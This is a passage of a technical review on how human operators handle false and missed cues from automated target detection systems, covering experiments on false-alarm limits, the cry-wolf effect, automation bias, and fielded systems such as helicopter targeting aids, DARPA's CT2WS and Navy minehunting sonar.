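The study concluded that people did worse with only false cues than with no cues, and did best when the cues marked all three vehicles. It recommended using a reliable cueing system or none.

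### Different images in each condition

The rows of that table aren't directly comparable, because the first averages all 180 images and each of the others covers a different set of 60. The observers also saw each set without cues, so the researchers could have compared performance with and without cues on the same 60 images, but their tables don't include that comparison.

The results on open ground suggest that the image sets differed in difficulty. With only false cues, all 12 observers found the launcher every time, compared with 95% without cues. Four boxes on empty ground are unlikely to have helped, so those images were probably easier than average. With all three vehicles cued, accuracy was only 86%, either because the cues drew people to the wrong vehicle or because those images were harder.

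At the cluttered sites, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. If the software marked four patches of background and no vehicles, the vehicles may not have stood out well, so people would also have had trouble finding them. Observers might have scored below average on those images even without the false cues.

Accuracy over all 180 images was the same with and without cues. So if false cues lowered accuracy by eight percentage points on one set of 60 images, the other cues must have raised it by an average of about four points on the other two sets. But the published averages are also consistent with the cues having had no effect, in which case observers would have scored about 71%, 80% and 88% on the three sets without them.

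Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, argued that tests must separate the effect of machine assistance from everything else that affects performance. A later experiment on person detection for driverless trains, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), avoided a similar problem by showing nearly all false alarms on the same images used for missed people, so the type of error did not depend on the image.

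The longer times in the false-cue condition may also reflect harder images. At the site with scattered trees, a correct answer took 14.5 seconds with only false cues and 8.6 seconds without cues. These times exclude wrong answers, so they cannot show whether some observers clicked on a false cue too hastily. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses research on medical images in which people relied too heavily on computer marks, especially when the marks appeared with the image instead of after a first judgement. See and colleagues also showed their cues with the image.

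### False cues that help and false cues that mislead

The last two rows of the table both show three false cues per image, but accuracy was 80% in one and 88% in the other. The images may explain this too, but another likely reason is that some false cues were useful. The researchers had told observers to look for three bright spots close together, so a cue on the van counted as a false alarm but helped show where the launcher was.

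A cue on the truck could make observers less accurate but more confident. When only the launcher and the truck were cued among scattered trees, observers were right 53% of the time, about what they would score by choosing between the two vehicles at random. Without cues, they were right 63% of the time on images of the same site. Their confidence was 4.3 with the cues and 3.1 without them. The cues may have convinced observers that they were looking at the right group of vehicles without helping them tell which was the launcher.

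### The limit of four false alarms

See and colleagues reviewed earlier work and say that accuracy appears to be highest when systems have a hit rate of at least 70% and four or fewer false alarms per image. The experiments they cite seem to support a lower limit on false alarms. Jauer and colleagues found that three false alarms removed the benefit, and Fulkerson found a significant improvement only with one false alarm. Becker and colleagues found a cut-off at a 70% hit rate, but it applied to users' ratings, and only with zero or one false alarm per display.

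See and colleagues suggest that cueing failed to improve overall accuracy in their experiment because the software's hit rate was only 67%. They had set that rate themselves by choosing images so that the launcher was cued in two-thirds of them. Another possible explanation, based on Jauer's result, is that three or four false cues per image were too many.

### Twenty false alarms in a helicopter scan

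In *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994), 12 operational Army pilots of the AH-64 attack helicopter coped with far more false alarms. Each simulated run began with the helicopter rising from behind cover. In the aided conditions, the sensors scanned an area 45 degrees wide and 6 degrees high, the helicopter dropped back out of sight, and the pilot checked the detections and sent a list of targets. In the manual condition, the pilot had to steer an infrared camera and build the list while exposed.

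The scenes contained zero, six, ten or 14 targets, along with rocks, dead trees, cows and wrecked vehicles. One aided system used only the infrared camera, while the other combined it with Longbow radar. Each ran at two thresholds:

| System | Targets detected | False alarms per scan | False alarms per square degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar, strict | 60% | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| Camera only, strict | 60% | 3.6 | 0.013 |
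| Camera and radar, loose | 90% | 4.5 | 0.017 |
| Camera only, loose | 90% | 19.8 | 0.073 |

The aided systems cut exposure to between 37 and 61 seconds. The manual task took 258 seconds according to the results section and over six minutes according to the discussion. Pilots left only 42 of 3,095 targets off their lists, and the miss rate did not differ between systems. Even the strict settings worked well, because pilots found most of the undetected targets themselves by looking around the detected ones.

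Pilots also accepted some false alarms, mostly wrecked vehicles. In the aided conditions, the systems produced about seven false alarms per scan, and pilots put an average of 0.7 non-targets on each list. So f, the share of false cues that the reviewer accepts, was at most about 10%. But the infrared picture was unusually clear, and De Maio and Becker note that this made the pilots' task easy.

False alarms slowed pilots down. Pilots finished their lists over 50 seconds sooner with the combined system than with the camera alone, which was no faster than the manual method. They could reject a non-target more quickly than accept and label a target, but each false alarm still added to the total time.

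Much of the delay came from the display. It showed the first 18 detections as small pictures in groups of six, which the pilot could accept or reject with a touch. To see any others, the pilot had to step through the 92 frames of the scan. Pilots spent more than twice as long on the frames as on the small pictures but processed fewer targets there. With the loose camera-only setting, false alarms alone could fill all 18 places. De Maio and Becker recommended showing every detection as a small picture. The limit of 18 came from the flight hardware of the time, so a better display would have raised the number of false alarms pilots could handle.

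The pilots rated the tactical value of the combined system at 5.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, the camera-only system at 5.3 and the manual system at 4.9. De Maio and Becker found that pilots perceived an improvement over the manual system only with the combined one. Pilots rated the camera-only system as highly as the combined system for reducing exposure, but this added little to its tactical value rating.

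### Searching with a neural network

In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019) had 120 participants search computer-generated outdoor scenes for people carrying weapons, sometimes with help from a neural-network detector. Each scene contained 20 people, up to three of them armed, and 37.5% of the scenes had no target. The detector drew red boxes around people it classified as armed and blue boxes around the others. Each participant did two 20-minute sessions, with the detector switched on in neither, one or both.

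The researchers analysed the scenes with small targets and split the participants into those who found more targets than the detector and those who found fewer. Both groups made fewer false alarms with its help. The results for sensitivity, d′, were:

| | Alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger observers | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Weaker observers | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| Detector | 2.78 | n/a |

Even with the detector's help, the weaker observers did worse than the detector alone. Under the formula in the section on detection thresholds, a weaker observer and the detector could have reached a combined d′ of 3.7 if their observations were independent. Some shortfall is expected because both looked at the same picture. The gains in d′ are also uncertain, because Deza and colleagues found no significant difference between second sessions with and without the detector.

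The detector's figures imply that it put a red box on about 2.5% of unarmed people, or roughly one every two scenes. That is as low as the level where Becker's observers began to see value in a system. Deza and colleagues did not vary the rate of false cues, so their results show that people can benefit from a modern detector with few false cues, but not how many more people could tolerate.

### Why the limits differ

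The experiments with one target per image suggest aiming for about one false cue per image. Three false cues gave no benefit in Jauer's experiment, and three or four gave no overall benefit in See's. Fulkerson's limit of four is possible but poorly supported. But "one per image" is a poor general rule, as converting the results to other units shows.

An image in See's experiment covered about 0.37 square kilometres, so one false cue per image would be 2.7 per square kilometre, and four would be almost 11. The Scientific Advisory Board's loose setting produced about one false alarm per square kilometre, or one in every two or three such images. That would meet a limit of one per image, but it would still keep 67 reviewers busy in the previous section's example. At the same setting, an image covering ten times as much ground would contain nearly four false alarms and exceed that limit.

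In the helicopter simulation, too, whether the false alarm rate was acceptable depends on the unit. The loose camera-only system produced 20 false alarms per scan, far above any of the per-image limits, but its rate per square degree was less than half the maximum that Becker and colleagues recommended.

The number of false cues an operator can check also depends on how long an unaided search takes. In See's experiment, four cues could save time only if each check took less than about 1.4 seconds. In the helicopter simulation, pilots would otherwise have had to steer a camera across 270 square degrees under enemy observation, so they could check many false alarms and still save time. The small pictures also helped, because pilots could judge each detection without finding it in a crowded scene.

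### Images with no target

In the experiments by Fulkerson and See, every image contained a target. An observer who knows this only has to choose the most likely candidate and never has to reject every cue. In a real search, rejecting every cue would usually be correct. If ten targets are spread over 1,000 square kilometres, at least 99.6% of images the size of See's contain no target.

Precision was also much higher than it would be on such a search. In Fulkerson's worst condition, one cue in nine was correct, compared with fewer than one in 100 at the Board's loose setting. A reviewer might miss more targets after a long run of empty images, or might become quicker at rejecting false cues. Experiments in which every image has a target cannot show either effect.

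The exceptions only partly solve this problem. De Maio and Becker included scenes without targets, but three-quarters of their conditions had at least six targets. Deza's participants saw a target in most scenes. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes online experiments in which people decided whether an image contained a perfectly formed letter T, with or without a box drawn by software. An image could contain no T, but each had at most one box.

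Detection software can produce many false cues when there is nothing to find. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that find objects the user names in words. In images without people, GLIP produced about 21 false detections of people per image at a threshold of 0.25, with at least one in every image. OWLv2 produced only a few after the researchers adapted it to the task. Searching for belongings as well as people substantially reduced the false detections of people for several models.

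Detectors have also produced many false cues on images from real searches. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes how Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from a search for a missing person. Although 79% of its detections on a standard test set had been correct, on the search frames it labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, missed members of the search team and gave no useful lead. On images from a police search over forest, other detectors had a precision below 3.5%, which means at least 27 false cues for each real one. These tests measured only the software, so they don't show how well a reviewer would have coped.

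A stricter threshold would remove many of these false cues, but the earlier example of boulders and trucks suggests that the remaining ones would be harder to reject. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), volunteers examined pairs of faces that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. They caught some of the errors, but a smaller share of those made at stricter thresholds. If the same is true of targets, a tenfold cut in false cues would produce less than a tenfold cut in the false alarms that get past the reviewer.

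## When operators ignore cues and when they accept them too readily

The operator's acceptance rates, h for true cues and f for false ones, change as the operator learns how often the machine is wrong. After many false cues, the operator may respond to the next one late or not at all, and this cry-wolf effect lowers h. A long run of correct cues may lead the operator to stop checking them, which raises f.

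### Compliance and reliance

Wickens and Colcombe describe operators' responses with two terms from Meyer, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on with other work while it is silent. In Meyer's account, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. A tank gunner whose aid often gives false alarms would be slow to turn the turret when cued, but could ignore the horizon between cues. If the aid often missed targets instead, the gunner would respond to every cue at once and keep scanning in between.

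Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects are separate. Their 32 students used a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In 40 of the 80 half-minute trials, the gauge left its safe range (a failure) and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid. The others heard a voice alarm that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The two imperfect alarms were each right in 60% of trials. The alarm prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The alarm prone to misses never gave a false alarm but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

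| | No aid | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure (with an aid, only when it sounded) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Agreed with true alarms | n/a | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with false alarms | n/a | n/a | 35% | n/a |
| Agreed with correct silence | n/a | 93% | 92% | 82% |

The misses affected only reliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it as fast as those with the perfect one but disagreed with its silence more often. The false alarms affected both. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid. They also tracked the target worse before any alarm had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. This aid never missed a failure,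 so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, so false alarms may lower trust in the whole aid. They also say the interruptions may have caused the harm, since the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and the miss-prone one in only eight.

Some of the students' caution was sensible. The alarm sounded in every trial with a failure and in 80% of those without one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, so it was very weak evidence of a failure. A rational operator would have checked the gauge as carefully as with no aid and done at least as well as the unaided group. These students did worse, and they agreed with 35% of the false alarms. An unbiased observer with the unaided group's d′ would wrongly report a failure in only about 6.5% of the trials without one. Frequent false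 alarms can therefore slow operators down without making them any better at rejecting false alarms. The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had only about eight students.

### The crossover near 70% reliability

Wickens and Dixon tried to find the point at which an unreliable aid becomes worse than none. According to *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), they used 35 data points from 20 studies to relate an aid's reliability to the difference between people's performance with and without it. The benefit disappeared at a reliability of about 70%. Reliability explained 41% of the variation, so the crossover for a particular system could easily be well above or below 70%.

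Researchers interpret the synthesis differently. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, take it to show that operators often ignore alerts from an aid that is less than about 70% reliable. Wickens and Colcombe cite it for the point that people may keep depending on a poor aid when they would do better to ignore it. The crossover describes performance, and either behaviour could produce it.

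The figure is also hard to apply to cueing. In experiments such as Dixon's, reliability means the share of all the machine's decisions that are correct, including decisions not to cue. When targets are rare, the machine is right not to cue in nearly every case. In the ten-target test from the first section, a threshold of 0.4 gives the right decision on 948 of 1,000 objects, so the machine is 95% reliable, yet 85% of its cues are false. A machine that never cued anything would be 99% reliable. A cueing system can therefore pass the 70% mark easily and still produce cues that aren't worth checking. A precision below 70% also doesn't mean that cueing has failed, because the comparison is with an unaided person, who may find very little when searching hundreds of square kilometres.

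Schuler's meta-analysis treated alarms and silences separately. As precision rose, people obeyed more of the alarms without checking them, and as misses became rarer, they accepted more of the silences without checking. Checking seemed to increase more with misses than with false alarms, but the statistical evidence for that difference was marginal.

### False alarms or misses for a tank gunner

The US Army was considering having the gunner of a future tank also control a robot vehicle, and Chen and Terrence compared the two kinds of error in a simulation of that job. Chen (2009) explains in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* that the gunner was chosen because, in a workload model, the gunner was overloaded less often than the commander or the driver. In the simulation, 24 students watched for targets around the tank, looked for others through the robot's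 camera and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds. A belt of eight vibrating pads and a dot on a display indicated the direction of a possible hostile target.

Each 15-minute run contained ten hostile targets and ten civilians, whom the aid was not designed to cue. The false-alarm-prone aid cued all ten hostile targets and gave eight false cues. The miss-prone aid cued only two hostile targets and gave no false cues. Both were 60% reliable by the usual definition. The students found these shares of the hostile targets and civilians:

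| Robot task | Hostile, false-alarm-prone aid | Hostile, miss-prone aid | Civilians, false-alarm-prone aid | Civilians, miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching its video | 78% | 61% | 33% | 58% |
| Supervising it as it drove itself | 55% | 53% | 44% | 47% |
| Driving it by remote control | 64% | 50% | 32% | 41% |

Although the false-alarm-prone aid pointed towards every hostile target, its users missed about a third of them. In an earlier experiment with a perfectly reliable aid, students found more than 80%. Users of the miss-prone aid found over half of the targets even though it cued only a fifth, so they must have done much of the searching themselves. That would also explain why they noticed more civilians.

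Which aid worked better depended on the students' attentional control, their ability to concentrate and switch between tasks, as measured by a questionnaire. Students with high scores did better with the miss-prone aid. They kept searching when it was silent, but they often failed to act on the false-alarm-prone aid's cues. Students with low scores did better with the false-alarm-prone aid. They followed its cues and found about as many targets as students with a reliable aid had, but they relied too much on the miss-prone aid's silence. The robot task showed the same pattern. The two groups reported similar trust in the aid, so asking only about trust would not have revealed the difference.

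This suggests that no single threshold suits every operator. But the finding is based on students' own ratings of their attention, with only about six people for each combination of aid and attention score. The miss-prone aid missed 80% of targets, a rate so high that few designers would choose it. With a lower miss rate, the performance of people who took the absence of a cue to mean there was no target would have suffered less.

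### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Frequent false alarms in real work don't always produce a cry-wolf effect. Air traffic control software alerts controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Where false alerts were more common, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond to them. They had often acted before the alert appeared.

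That last finding may explain much of the result, because the controllers were watching the traffic themselves and a true alert often confirmed something they already knew. An analyst who looks only at what the software marks doesn't have that separate knowledge to rely on.

Other studies found higher rates of false or unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in upper airspace over West Africa to be false. These rates don't show how controllers treated the true alerts, and a cry-wolf effect would be almost impossible to measure in the West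 African data because only two alerts were true.

A missing response is also weak evidence of the effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief. A delayed response can be harmless. In some conditions, the student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study responded about a second later when the alert was prone to false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately, perhaps because the aircraft's paths had become clearer by the time they looked.

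So a cry-wolf effect is not inevitable when half the alerts are false and the operator is watching anyway. Wide-area searches usually meet neither condition.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, divide the resulting errors into omission (failing to act because the machine gave no alert) and commission (acting on the machine's wrong advice). A reviewer who accepts a false cue because the machine flagged it makes an error of commission, which adds to f.

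In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured how readily people change an answer on a machine's advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by a few visible features, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

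Participants switched answers in 23% of cases. If the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted the first answer in about half of all cases. They therefore switched in nearly half of the disagreements, assuming few abandoned an answer the adviser supported.

Experience with AI made a modest difference. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to people with a little knowledge overestimating how well they understand the technology. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the chance of changing an answer by less than two percentage points.

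Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because taking advice can be sensible. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 of five aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely do a task risk little accuracy by following advice, and participants had no reason to suspect from the descriptions that this adviser was no better than chance.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 participants in the first survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched about 60% as often. The paper gives two sets of rates, 14% against 23% and 6.5% against 11.6%, so the ratio is more reliable than the rates themselves. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public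 made almost no distinction between the two. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, the public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9% of trials.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' caution, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. Skill at recognising targets may protect a reviewer from bad advice at least as well as education about AI does.

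A more accurate machine may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This fits Schuler's finding that people check fewer alarms as precision rises. If an improved machine produces half as many false alarms, but its reviewer checks less and accepts twice the share of them, as many false alarms get through as before.

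### Why a stricter machine leaves harder false alarms

The face recognition study from the previous section, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, shows how much harder false alarms can become to spot as the threshold rises. Its 801 volunteers, who had no training in comparing faces, each judged 12 pairs of photographs. Nine were wrong matches made by a commercial algorithm, and three showed the same person. The researchers took the wrong matches from three bands of similarity score. The algorithm would match pairs in the lowest band only at a loose threshold, but it would match those in the highest band even at much stricter thresholds.

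The reviewers accepted 8.5% of the wrong matches in the lowest score band, about 10% in the middle band and 21% in the highest. The algorithm gives high scores to strong resemblances, and people evidently respond to much of the same resemblance. The trucks in the earlier example are hard to reject for the same reason.

Each step to a stricter setting cuts the machine's false matches tenfold. Combining this with the reviewers' error rates gives a rough estimate of how many false matches would remain after review, for every million comparisons between different people:

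| Machine's false match rate | False matches sent to reviewers | Share accepted | False matches after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11% | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 21% | 2 |

The stricter machine still gives the better result, but cutting its errors a hundredfold cuts the errors left after review only about fortyfold. A designer who measured f at the loosest setting and assumed it would stay the same would expect fewer than one false match at the strictest setting, instead of two. In the estimate, the few pairs that scored above the highest band count as no harder than those in it. But the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band, so reviewers would probably accept a smaller share of ordinary pairs.

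The choice of algorithm mattered too, even though all four had comparable accuracy. In the highest band, the reviewers' sensitivity and bias imply that they accepted roughly 17% of the wrong matches from the two best algorithms and 29% from the worst. But each algorithm contributed only three pairs to each band, so one unusually similar pair could account for much of the difference, however many reviewers took part.

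The reviewers did not see the algorithm's verdicts, so automation bias did not affect these results. A border officer usually knows that the machine has declared a match, and may also know that it is rarely wrong at a strict setting. That officer would face harder false matches with less reason to doubt them. The volunteers' h was also poor, at only 67% of true matches accepted. Trained examiners would probably do better, and these percentages can't be assumed to hold for vehicles. The same effect is still likely wherever false matches that the machine scores highly also look convincing to people.

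### Graded cues and access to the evidence

A graded cue shows how confident the machine is, so an operator can respond to strong cues at once and leave doubtful ones until later. Wickens and Colcombe tested this by adding an amber or spoken "maybe" alert between silence and a full alert. In the first of their two experiments, real conflicts were more common at higher alert levels, occurring in 81% of full alerts, 48% of "maybe" alerts and 28% of silences. But the extra grade brought no general benefit. Pilots responded faster with graded alerts when the tracking task was easy but slower when it was hard, and their average tracking error rose from 265 to 282.

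Wickens and Colcombe also cite two earlier experiments with better results. In one, graded alerts improved detection when a second task was difficult. In the other, they made a visual search more accurate, but the participants had nothing else to do. In Schuler's research, people given figures for the alarm's reliability adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who weren't. The evidence for graded cues is mixed, and they can slow the operator down at the busiest times. Ranking cues by score uses the same information without requiring the reviewer to interpret it.

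Giving operators access to the evidence behind an alarm has stronger support as a remedy for the cry-wolf effect. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, with alarms whose precision ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants ignored many of the imprecise alarms when they could not check them, but far fewer when they could, even if checking took more effort. They began ignoring alarms again when the researchers made their other task more demanding.

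An image analyst can usually see what caused a cue right away, because the cue is a box drawn on the image. A gunner cued by a vibrating belt has to turn the turret to look, often while doing something else. Ignored cues are therefore a greater danger in a vehicle than at a ground station.

Checking takes time, and operators may decide it isn't worth it. Dixon's students took 1.3 seconds longer to respond to true alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid than from the perfect one, apparently because they were double-checking the gauge. Checking a vehicle in a radar image might take a minute. Schuler's participants gave up some accuracy in detecting threats so they could focus more on a tracking task. Seeing the evidence also does little to help operators reject false cues that look real. The face reviewers had both photographs and no time limit, and they still accepted a fifth of the hardest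 wrong matches.

### Test targets and first judgements

A supervisor can mix cues with known answers into the reviewer's queue. Seeded targets might stop a reviewer from assuming that every cue is false, and seeded false cues would show whether the reviewer is still checking. The face recognition experiment used a similar method, making one in every four pairs a true match so that reviewers would not get used to answering "different". But every reviewer saw the same proportion of matches, so the experiment can't show whether that proportion helped. None of the other experiments in this section tested seeding.

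Seeding can also lead the reviewer to accept cues on weaker evidence. In the earlier search of 1,000 square kilometres, the loose setting produced 1,009 cues, nine of them real. Adding 50 seeded targets would raise the share of cues that show a target, real or seeded, from under 1% to nearly 6%. If the reviewer adjusted fully to the new share, h would rise from 72% to 86% and f from 0.09% to about 0.45%. The system would detect 7.7 real targets instead of 6.5, but produce four or five false alarms instead of one. Checking the seeded cues would take an extra 50 minutes at a minute each.

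Seeded false cues can measure f, but only slowly. If a reviewer accepts two out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and reviewing those 100 cues at a minute each takes 100 minutes. As in any test of f, the seeded cues should come from the machine's own past errors.

Another remedy is to ask for the reviewer's judgement before showing the machine's. All of Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered first and still switched in 23% of cases, so committing to an answer doesn't stop people from changing it. No group saw the advice before answering, so it is unclear how much the first judgement helped. Asking for one does let a supervisor check how often the machine's answer changes a reviewer's mind and whether the change was right.

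The time needed for reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the software's depends on what they have to judge. Software could show a small picture of each candidate and hide the label and score until the reviewer has answered, which might add only a few seconds. The reviewer would still know that the software had picked out the object, and would still see any resemblance to a target that had caused a false alarm. To guard against errors of omission, the reviewer would have to search the whole image before seeing any cues. Analysts looking for missile sites needed 2.3 seconds per square kilometre. At that rate, searching the images from a sensor that covers 4,000 square kilometres an hour would occupy two or three people full-time, not counting the time to check cues.

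## Cueing systems used in minehunting, border watch and imagery analysis

The effort needed to check a cue varies widely among cueing systems. A soldier can judge a small picture in a fraction of a second, but a navy may have to send a vehicle back to an object on the seabed, and a border agent may have to drive to a sensor in the desert.

| System | What the software flags | Who checks it | What a false alarm costs |
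|---|---|---|---|
| CT2WS threat warning | Possible people and vehicles in a wide camera view | A soldier wearing a cap that reads brain signals | A glance, or a needless warning |
| Minehunting sonar | Mine-like objects in the water or on the seabed | A sonar operator, then an underwater camera | Search time and sometimes a mine-destroying charge |
| JSTARS radar aircraft | Missile launchers in radar images | A workstation operator | A fighter sent to the wrong place |
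| Project Maven | Vehicles and other objects in drone and satellite images | An image analyst | The analyst's time, or a wrong target report |
| Border sensors and towers | Movement near the border | A Border Patrol agent | A wasted trip |
| Live facial recognition | Faces that resemble someone on a watchlist | A police officer | A mistaken stop |

### Filtering cues with brain signals

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS) in 2008 for soldiers who have to watch a wide area without radar or drones. *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (DARPA, 2012) describes a tripod-mounted 120-megapixel video camera with a 120-degree field of view. Software picks out possible targets and shows them to the operator at about ten images a second. The operator wears a cap with electrodes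 that detect the P-300, an electrical response the brain produces when something unusual appears. The computer then marks the image that caused the response, so the operator doesn't have to press anything.

In tests without radar, the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding an operator wearing the cap reduced this to five an hour, and the system recognised 91% of targets. The reviewer therefore accepted about 0.6% of false cues (f), compared with up to 10% for the helicopter pilots described earlier. The reviewer must also have accepted at least 91% of true cues (h), because review could not recover targets that the software had missed. These figures imply a d′ of at least 3.8, slightly higher than that of the reviewer in the earlier examples who accepted 95% of true cues and 2% of false ones.

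The speed of the check matters as much as its accuracy. At a minute each, 810 false alarms would take 13.5 hours to review, so one person could not keep up. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* describes a laboratory task from the same programme in which each candidate was a half-second clip of five images. At that speed, reviewing 810 false alarms would take about seven minutes.

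The test probably made the system look better than it would in the field, because targets appeared far more often than they would on a real watch. DARPA reports 2,304 "target events" an hour without defining the term. If that number covers everything the software flagged, about 65% of the cues were real. If it covers only real targets, at least 72% were. A sentry might see one intruder in a ten-hour night. Even with the cap, five false alarms an hour would add up to 50 over that night, so fewer than one warning in 50 would be real. That may still be acceptable if each warning only makes the sentry look again, but soldiers who had to leave their post to investigate would soon tire of it.

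On such a night, f might also differ from 0.6%. The P-300 method depends on targets being a small minority of what the viewer sees. The laboratory task used nine background clips for every clip with a target. If most of the cues in the field test were real, the system would probably have needed to mix in background images to get a clear signal. On a quiet night, by contrast, the operator's brain would have almost nothing to respond to for hours.

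DARPA tested the system in desert at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, tropical terrain in Hawaii and open country at Camp Roberts in California. It reported only one set of false alarm figures, although the rate probably differed between these landscapes. HRL Laboratories also reported a recognition rate above 90% in *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)*, but this is not independent confirmation because HRL developed the system. Adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100%, which fits the earlier argument for giving a reviewer a second source of information, but DARPA did not report how many false alarms the radar added.

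### Mine-like contacts

In minehunting, sonar detects an object, and the software or an operator classifies it as mine-like or not. Someone then identifies each mine-like object, usually with a camera, and if it is a mine, a diver or a small explosive vehicle called a neutraliser destroys it. A false alarm at the classification stage is a rock, an old anchor or a piece of scrap that stays on the list of contacts to be identified.

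Unlike a mistaken attack on land, blowing up a rock on the seabed rarely hurts anyone, but a missed mine can sink a ship. In the cost rule, C is therefore small and V is very large, so the classification threshold should be as low as time and equipment allow.

The US Navy's Littoral Combat Ship controlled an uncrewed vehicle that towed a sonar called the AN/AQS-20A. The Navy set a maximum for the sonar's false classification density, the number of contacts wrongly classified as mine-like per unit of area searched, which is equivalent to false alarms per square kilometre. The sonar did not meet this requirement, according to the fiscal 2015 report from the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E. DOT&E published neither the limit nor the measured density, so they can't be compared with the radar figures in earlier sections.

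Each false contact that stays on the list takes time to identify and may use up a neutraliser, and the ship carries few of them. In the 2015 trials, helicopter crews launched 107 practice neutralisers at 66 targets, or 1.6 per target. If crews used as many on each rock, ten rocks misidentified as mines would use up about 16 neutralisers.

The vehicle could search on its own beyond the horizon, but it could send back pictures for identifying objects on the seabed only when the ship was within line of sight. To check a contact in a long shipping channel, the ship would have had to follow the vehicle through water that other searches had already cleared. DOT&E estimated that clearing those areas would have nearly tripled the time needed in the 2015 trials. Operators had also struggled in 2012 to identify objects in murky water.

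### A second pass to remove false contacts

The Navy tried to remove false contacts by searching the same area more than once and comparing the results, because a rock may look like a mine from one direction and not from another. According to DOT&E, this reduced the density of false contacts to the acceptable level in some conditions but made little difference in others. The extra passes also undermined the plan for clearing large areas, because the Navy had based its predicted search rates on a sonar that needed only one pass.

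Simple arithmetic shows when a second pass is worth the time. Suppose the sonar covers a square kilometres an hour, each square kilometre produces d false contacts, and each of those takes T hours to revisit. A second pass takes 1/a hours per square kilometre. If it removes a share s of the false contacts, it saves s × d × T hours, so it pays when

s × d × T > 1/a

Suppose a sonar covers two square kilometres an hour, revisiting a contact takes 15 minutes, and a second pass removes 80% of false contacts. The second pass saves time over revisiting every contact only if there are more than 2.5 false contacts per square kilometre. A shortage of neutralisers would justify a second pass at a lower density.

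The second pass can also remove real mines from the list. If each pass correctly classifies 90% of mines, the errors are independent, and the crew keeps only contacts that appear in both passes, 81% of the mines stay on the list. Requiring matching classifications from two munitions before an attack led to more missed targets for the same reason. A missed target on land survives, while a missed mine may lead a commander to send ships through water that still contains it.

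Sonar time was scarce in the trials because the equipment often broke down. Shore-based staff spent about 38 hours on maintenance for each hour of minehunting, and the ship averaged only five hours of minehunting a week with this sonar. Searching the same water again for an hour therefore used a fifth of an average week's minehunting time.

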